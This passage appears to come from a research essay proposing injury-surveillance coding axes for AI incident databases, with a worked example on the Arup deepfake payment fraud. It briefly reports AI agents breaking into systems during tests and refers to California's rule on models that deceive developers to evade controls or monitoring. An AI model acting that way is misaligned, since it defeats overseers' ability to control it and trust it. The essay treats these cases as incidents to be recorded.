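The AI Incident Tracker relies on a language model because people can't keep up with the volume of reports. When Mylius introduced the tool in April 2025, spot checks suggested that its ratings of harm severity differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents. Sparse or inconsistent reports explained some of the larger disagreements.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the newest test, in which two expert reviewers and eight models classified ten incidents. Agreement between the reviewers was low, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the models agreed with the reviewers' final risk levels less often than they would have by chance. After the team added five clarifications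 to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

That is a low standard for severity. The comparison also favours the models, because the team scored them against labels the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. A single reviewer would probably have matched those labels more closely than they matched the other reviewer's. The team also tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, but it plans a larger study with separate incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, still describes systematic validation as incomplete, although the tool has classified 1,600 incidents.

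Language models seem to do better on narrower questions. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a model whether incidents matched a precisely defined type. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, kappa averaged 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The model did worse than people on one part of the vehicle question, whether the specified harm had happened (0.51 against 0.80). Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check, since they ran one model once and had only three or four human raters per topic.

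*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) comes closest to testing the activity axis, although it coded work tasks, which aren't always what the harmed person was doing. It used a language model to identify which of 171 tasks were exposed to AI in 286 incidents. Two researchers agreed at a kappa of 0.89. The model's agreement with their consensus was 0.76, and rose to 0.97 once the instructions required both the task and the sector to match. Both figures for the model come from the same 100 incidents, so 0.97 may be too high.

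A more capable model would probably apply the rules more consistently, but it couldn't recover a fact that no report contains. If it has to choose a category anyway, it will guess. Mengesha and colleagues reduced this risk by telling their model to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt.

### Which axes a news report can fill

An AI incident coder usually has only news reports written to answer other questions, while a nurse can ask an injured person where they were and what they were doing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases built from these reports lack activity logs and details of the system and the tools it used. Such databases can be used to sort incidents into broad categories, but two vehicle collisions may look alike in them even if different parts of the software failed.

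Combining databases wouldn't help much. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, and finds only six compatible fields.

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI incident reports contain the answers to the injury axes. The judgements below are illustrative.

| Axis | What news reports often include | What they often omit |
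|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody used AI to attack or deceive | What the developer intended |
| Mechanism | The last steps before the harm | The technical failure behind them |
| Object | Product and company | Version, and whether the AI function was running |
| Place | Country, city or platform | Type of place, unless the harm was physical |
| Activity | What a named victim was doing | What people in a large group were doing |
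| Alcohol and other drugs | Very little | Nearly everything |

News reports may describe the victim's activity better than emergency records do, at least when a story has one main victim. Journalists like to set a scene, which is why Robert Williams's AIID record includes a sentence about him at his office. To code the object axis, coders will usually need a recall notice, a court filing or an investigator's report.

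### More axes, more empty cells

The case against a multi-axis record is that it would be mostly blank. Even the ICECI's four-item minimum was often incomplete in the American pilot. If gaps on one axis were unrelated to gaps on the others, the share of complete records would be:

0.983 (intent) × 0.995 (mechanism) × 0.607 (place) × 0.589 (activity) ≈ 0.35

Gaps probably cluster in the same records, which would raise the share of complete records, but it couldn't exceed 59 percent, the figure for activity alone. Adding three more axes, each answered in half of all cases, would cut the 35 percent to about 4 percent. The complete records would also be unrepresentative, since AI incidents with detailed public records are often the ones that went to court.

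Before the full ICECI was finished, injury researchers worried about the burden of collecting data. The CDC designed its short version for emergency departments, and Yvette Holder, Etienne Krug and colleagues proposed other short versions for countries with limited resources. Coding took a median of three or four minutes per case. At four minutes each, coding 1,618 AIID incidents would take about 108 hours. Long court complaints and double coding would add to that, but finding the missing facts would probably take far more time.

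Jia and colleagues suggest coding a minimal core set for every death and coding fully only for specific questions. An AI incident database could require less coding in the same way, as long as nobody reads a blank optional field as a "no".

Another is to keep a short description of the event, which Annest and Pogostin wanted as an essential part of every version of the ICECI because it helped them check the codes and could support more detailed coding later. The AIID already keeps descriptions and links to its source reports, so if a new axis proved useful, coders could apply it to old incidents, but only where those texts recorded the relevant details.

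Information-state codes address the blanks by recording how much anyone knows. Jia and colleagues used them mainly for alcohol and drugs. The illustrative examples below apply their states to whether a car's driver-assistance software was on during a crash.

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The car's log shows that it was on |
| Suspected | A witness saw the driver's hands off the wheel |
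| No evidence | Investigators checked and found no sign of it |
| Unknown | Investigators tried to find out, but the log was unreadable |
| Not documented | The news story doesn't mention it |
| Not applicable | The car has no such software |

According to Jia and colleagues, the rules for routine ICD mortality coding require coders to ignore expressions of doubt such as "probably". That would be a bad rule for AI incidents, because many reports of them are allegations. Jia and colleagues also suggest recording why investigators couldn't determine a cause of death, because a decomposed body and an investigation that stopped early are different problems. For an AI incident, the reason might be a deleted transcript or a company's refusal to share its logs.

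These codes can make a database look more complete than it is. Jia and colleagues filled in the alcohol field for 93.6 percent of non-natural deaths, but many of those entries recorded only "unknown" or "no evidence". A database should therefore report the share of known answers separately from the share of filled fields. Coders may also disagree about which state to record. A second specialist recoded 50 of the Heidelberg cases, but the comparison covered only whether each field had a code, not whether the codes matched.

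Few analyses need every axis at once, which is the best answer to the objection. In the American pilot, 39 percent of records had no place recorded, but at least 97.8 percent had both a mechanism and an intent, which is enough for the standard injury table.

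## An AI incident record built on the injury axes

An AI incident record would avoid many blank fields if it had a small core that coders can fill from news reports, plus extra questions for the cases that need them. Injury researchers have built derived schemes like this before. A European Commission coding manual took its 20 data elements from an early version of the ICECI and two other sources. The illustrative record below, which isn't an existing standard, combines real ICECI codes with fields suited to AI.

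### The core and its modules

| Core axis | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Pathway | The underlying and direct steps, each marked for whether AI took part |
| AI system and other objects | Product, AI function and version, then any other things that mattered |
| Setting | Type of place, online platform and deployer |
| Activity | What the affected person was doing, and their relation to the system |
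| Intent | Separate entries for developer, deployer, user and attacker |

As in the ICECI, a coder opens a module only when a core answer calls for it.

| Core answer | Module | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Physical injury | ICECI mechanism and object codes, and the ICD code for the injury |
| Synthetic content deceives a person | Deception | The person impersonated, the channel, the request, and how the deception came to light |
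| A decision or a missing service | Decision | What the person was entitled to, who reviewed the decision, and whether an appeal was possible |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | The ICECI's risk factors, and what the AI system wrote |
| An AI agent acted | Conduct | Whether the agent made an error, used unauthorised means or broke a restriction |
| Any entry that covers a group | Exposure | Numbers harmed and exposed, and over what period |

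For the Cruise crash, the coder would fill in the physical-injury module and enter a transport event (1.1). For a refused loan, the coder would skip the module, and its empty fields would not count as missing data. Each entry has a source, a date and a state, such as confirmed, alleged, pending, undetermined or unspecified. A short description of the event accompanies the codes.

The core omits sector and type of harm because CSET and the OECD already record them. A database should keep those fields next to the new ones.

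### A payment fraud in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email, seemingly from the chief financial officer at the UK head office, with an invitation to a group video call about confidential transactions. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator that doesn't name the firm, gives the police account. Fraudsters had prerecorded the video for the call, probably using public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, so there was no real interaction. They gave the employee instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message.

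The firm had lost about HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. About a week passed between the first contact and the firm's own inquiries. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

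| Field | Illustrative entry | State |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying pathway | Other specified: an email impersonating an executive | Police account; AI involvement unspecified |
| Direct pathway | Synthetic content deceives a person; AI took part | Confirmed by Arup |
| AI system | Voice and video generation; product, developer and version not identified | Pending, June 2024 |
| Other objects | Email, video-call service, instant messaging, bank accounts | Police account |
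| Type of place | Somewhere in Hong Kong | Unspecified |
| Online platform | A video-call service | Name unspecified |
| Deployer | The fraudsters | Identity pending, June 2024 |
| Activity | Paid work | Confirmed |
| Relation to the system | Recipient of its output | Confirmed |
| Intent of attacker, who was also deployer and user | Deliberate: fraud | Police account |
| Intent of developer | None recorded | Unspecified |
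| *Deception:* person impersonated | Chief financial officer, with other senior staff in press accounts | Police and press accounts |
| *Deception:* live or recorded | Recorded | Police account |
| *Deception:* request | Confidential payments | Police account |
| *Deception:* payments | 15 transfers to five local accounts, about HK$200 million | Police account |
| *Deception:* how it came to light | The employee checked with head office | Press account |
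| *Physical injury* | Module not opened | Not applicable |

The relation and activity entries needed new rules. The employee did not use the deepfake software, and the fake showed somebody else, so neither "user" nor "subject" fits. "Bystander" is also wrong, because the employee was the person the fraudsters were trying to fool. The relation field therefore needs a fourth value, "recipient". The money belonged to Arup, but a company has no activity in the ICECI's sense. When an organisation bears the loss, the coder should record the activity of the person through whom the harm passed.

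In the Robert Williams case, the deployer field best identified who could have prevented the harm. In this case it identifies only the fraudsters, so the activity field is more useful. The employee was at work, so the employer could have required a second person to approve large transfers, or a call to the officer's known number to confirm them.

Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) lists companies, hospitals and banks among the alleged victims. A sector field would put such frauds in separate categories. If the people deceived were at work, as seems likely, an analyst could find these frauds together by searching for incidents coded as both paid work and synthetic content.

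Whether a call is live or recorded also affects prevention. Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and to test them with questions. Either test would probably have exposed a recording, but a live fake might pass. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, describes making a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software. It wasn't very convincing, but Greig has no obvious expertise in making deepfakes, and the tools may have improved since.

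### The same fraud under CSET and MIT

The AIID's entry for the fraud, *Alleged Deepfake CFO Scam Reportedly Costs Multinational Engineering Firm Arup $25 Million*, has machine-applied MIT labels. CSET's annotators don't appear to have coded it, so the CSET column below is illustrative. All four of CSET's elements seem to be present, because Arup suffered a financial loss directly linked to an AI system's output.

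| Question | New record | CSET | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the harm? | Amount lost | Tangible harm: financial loss | No field |
| Which sector? | No field | Professional, scientific and technical activities | No field |
| Who meant it? | Fraudsters; developer unspecified | Somebody used the system to do harm | Human, intentional |
| How did it happen? | Email, then a recorded call | A direct link to AI | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
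| What was the deceived person doing? | Paid work | No field | No field |

An analyst could answer several questions only from the new record:

- What was the employee doing when the fraudsters made contact?
- Did AI take part from the first step, or only later?
- Was the call live or recorded?
- What exposed the fraud?
- Does anybody know what the software's developer intended?

The third and fourth of these come from the deception module, and CSET or MIT could add the same questions without adopting any injury axes. The axes themselves most clearly add the activity, the order of the steps and the separate entry for the developer.

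MIT's labels also group the Arup fraud with very different entries in the AI Incident Database. A survey of deepfake scams against American and British businesses has the same subdomain, entity and timing, although a survey isn't an event. An earlier fraud, in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice, has the same entity, timing and intent.

For the object axis, the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists both "unknown voice cloning technology" and "unknown video call technology" as implicated systems. If the second means the service that carried the call, it belongs with the other objects, since it presumably worked normally. The date also needs checking, because the AIID gives 2 February 2024, four days after the police received the report.

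OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024), the AIM entry, correctly gives the harm as economic and the affected party as a business. But its AI-generated explanation of why the case qualifies describes non-consensual images, extortion and cyberstalking, none of which is in the police account. The entry also puts the case in financial services, perhaps because the first news reports described a finance worker and didn't name Arup. If each field had a source and a date, an editor could see which ones to recheck after Arup came forward in May.

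### Pathway against intent

The table below adapts the standard injury table to AI, replacing mechanisms with pathways. Each case appears under the first pathway in which AI took part. "Unintentional" includes complications of medical care, and "official action" extends the ICECI's "legal intervention" to decisions about benefits.

| Pathway | Unintentional | Deliberate harm to others | Self-harm | Official action |
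|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Cruise crash | | | |
| A person acts on a false output | Erin Ralph's stroke (alleged) | | | Williams's arrest; arrest over a mistranslated post |
| Somebody applies a decision to a person | | | | Dutch childcare benefits |
| Synthetic content deceives a person | | Arup fraud | | |
| Content harms the person who sees it | | | Mathias Habib's death (alleged) | |
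| An AI agent acts on property or systems | Claude break-ins during tests | | | |
| Other specified | | Florida State University shooting (alleged) | | |

This table illustrates the method with cases chosen because they were difficult to code. A full or empty cell is therefore not evidence of how common that kind of incident is.

The false-output row puts a sinus operation next to two arrests. They differ in sector and harm, but in all three cases somebody allegedly relied on a system's output without checking it enough, so an organisation that wants to improve such checks could learn from the whole row. The columns group cases differently. One column contains the Arup fraud and the Florida shooting, which involve unrelated technologies and harms, but a company that wants to detect malicious users would want to study both.

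An analyst can already cross-tabulate MIT's domains with its intent field, but the result is harder to use because one domain, "malicious actors and misuse", largely repeats that field.

The Florida case is under "other specified" because no named pathway covers a case where the attacker, not the victims, read the chatbot's replies. If more such cases arrive, the editors will need to add a new code carefully.

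### Bridge tables and revisions

A new scheme loses much of its value if nobody can compare its figures with older ones. The ICECI's developers used a bridge table, which maps two schemes onto each other at a level coarse enough for both. In RIVM's version, ICD-10's single place category for trade and service areas corresponds to two ICECI codes (7 and 11). An analyst can add the two ICECI counts to get the ICD-10 figure, but can't recover the two counts from the ICD-10 figure.

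An illustrative bridge from the new record to MIT's labels might begin like this:

| New record | MIT labels |
|---|---|
| Synthetic content deceives a person; attacker deliberate | Malicious actors and misuse; human; intentional |
| Physical injury; AI took part; nobody meant harm | AI system safety, failures and limitations; AI; unintentional |
| A person acts on a false output; official action | No single match |

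The third row has no match because a wrongful arrest could go under discrimination, system failure or something else, depending on the facts. It's better to leave such a row open than to force a match and produce a trend that comes from the conversion.

Bridge tables also need testing. RIVM's table assigns every ICECI mechanism code under 2, except firearms (2.2.2), to cutting and piercing, but it also assigns 2.2 to natural and environmental causes, so an analyst who follows it literally will count some injuries twice.

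Under the ICECI's revision rules, a minor revision never changes the meaning of an existing code, so a fall coded under one minor version is still a fall under the next. Editors of an AI database should follow the same rule for the Florida case and add a pathway for content that leads somebody to harm another person. If they stretched "content harms the person who sees it" to cover the shooting, old and new counts under that code would mean different things.

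When editors add a code, some cases that would have gone under "other specified" go under the new code instead, so "other specified" shrinks even though its wording stays the same. Each record should state which version of the scheme the coder used, and the editors should recheck old "other specified" cases against their descriptions before anybody publishes a trend.

Together, the two borrowings help with categories that become outdated as technology changes. Pathways should need fewer revisions than a list of technologies, since a fake voice deceives a parent in much the same way whichever kind of model produced it. But some technologies create new pathways. A list of pathways from 2019 might well have had no code for an AI agent that deletes a company's records, and no revision rule could have added one in advance.

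### Legal reporting duties

Mandatory reports could supply facts that journalists don't have. Sidhu and colleagues compared three laws in their July 2026 review. The last column below applies the illustrative record to their findings.

| Law | What companies must report | Axes a report would supply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | AI system, including version; partly pathway |
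| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; some deception of the developer by a model | AI system; partly pathway, intent and conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same "critical safety incidents" as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |

The EU's reporting deadlines are 2 days for an infrastructure incident, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York originally tied its definition to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage, but lawmakers replaced this with California's wording.

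The European Commission's reporting template covers the object axis best, with fields for a product's serial or batch number and its software version, details that news reports usually omit. For mechanism, it includes only questions about what went wrong and the likely cause. Its questions about who suffered harm focus on users, so reports could leave out people like Williams and the pedestrian in the Cruise crash.

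California's law is closer to the proposed conduct module. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Claude break-ins probably wouldn't qualify under the law, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and nobody was injured.

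The Arup fraud would probably fall outside all three laws even if it had happened in Paris or San Francisco. Nobody has publicly identified the software's developer, and SB 53 is about frontier models and catastrophic risks. None of the three definitions depends on what the affected person was doing or the type of place where the incident happened, so a database would still have to get both from other sources.

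Sidhu and colleagues' own template would help more. It has initial, follow-up and final reports, options to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and separate fields for a system's intended and actual use. The actual-use field still describes the system's task, though, so a database would need to add one question about what the affected person was doing.

### Templates from aviation, medicine and software security

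Injury surveillance is only one possible model, and other industries have more experience of getting people to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine of these industries. In aviation, the US regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. A study cited in the paper estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in its database and added information to another 7 percent.

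No public AI database has coverage like that. Aviation's reporting system is a way to collect facts and the injury axes are a way to arrange them, so an AI database could use both. If there is money for only one, it should probably go to the reporting system, because crude categories are easier to fix later than missing facts.

Aviation's approach has a drawback, however. Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it. An intent axis makes this problem worse, since a developer might describe a near miss frankly in a confidential report but refuse to fill in "intent of developer". An investigator might therefore have to complete that field in confidential reports.

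Drug safety is a better model for harm from an identifiable product. Patients, doctors and companies can all report to the American system, MedWatch, using different forms. This could work well for a chatbot that gives wrong doses, since many small reports about one product and version may reveal a pattern that no single user can see. It would work badly for the Arup fraud, because the victims don't know which product the criminals used and the criminals won't report it.

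Software security catalogues give each vulnerability its own number, and engineers can fix it before anybody exploits it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) applies this idea to AI. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its site. AVID sorts them by effect (security, ethics or performance) and by stage of development.

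A flaw that has not yet harmed anyone belongs in a vulnerability catalogue, because there is no victim to describe in an injury-based record. An example is a language model that rates a neutral sentence differently depending on the country it mentions. But many AI harms involve no software vulnerability. Greig calls the Arup fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and stresses that the fraudsters compromised none of the firm's systems. A database could link the two kinds of record by including a vulnerability number in the AI system field and omitting it for cases like Arup's.

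### A trial of the new record

The injury axes would add value if they helped people find preventable cases they would otherwise miss. Agreement between coders isn't enough to show this, since coders could agree perfectly on an axis that nobody uses. Annest and Pogostin's pilot is a useful precedent for testing whether coders can apply a shortened scheme to real records, but a trial for AI also needs to test whether the codes help people find those cases.

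One design would begin with 200 AIID incidents, excluding every case used to develop the pathways. Before coding starts, regulators, employers, schools and banks would each write questions about prevention. A bank might ask which frauds a call to a known number could have stopped. A school might ask which incidents harmed pupils while they were doing schoolwork. A panel would then read all the source reports and decide which incidents fit each question.

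Analysts who hadn't seen the panel's answers would look for the same incidents in three ways:

1. using complete CSET and MIT labels
2. using those labels and the new record
3. using a language model to search the source reports, with no codes

Coders would have to complete the CSET and MIT labels before comparing them with the new record. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most AIID entries have only the basic fields, and a comparison with incomplete labels would make the new record look better than it is. If two people each coded every incident under both approaches, and each coding took ten minutes, the work would take about 133 hours.

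The main measures would be recall, the share of relevant incidents that an analyst finds, and precision, the share of the incidents found that are relevant. If each method had its own sample, distinguishing 80 percent recall from 60 percent would take roughly 80 relevant incidents per method. Using the same incidents for all three methods should reduce that number, but a question with only five relevant incidents would provide very little evidence on its own. The trial should combine results across questions, and the organisers should choose the questions before seeing any results.

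The analysts should also repeat the search with one axis removed at a time. If recall doesn't fall without the activity axis, coders can stop filling it in. The same test applies to the developer's intent, which will often be unspecified anyway.

The language model is the strongest alternative to the new record, because a good one may be able to infer from a news story that an employee was at work, even if nobody has coded it. If the model finds as many relevant incidents as analysts using the new record, and returns the same results when somebody repeats the search a month later, the editors would do better to spend the 133 hours getting fuller source reports.
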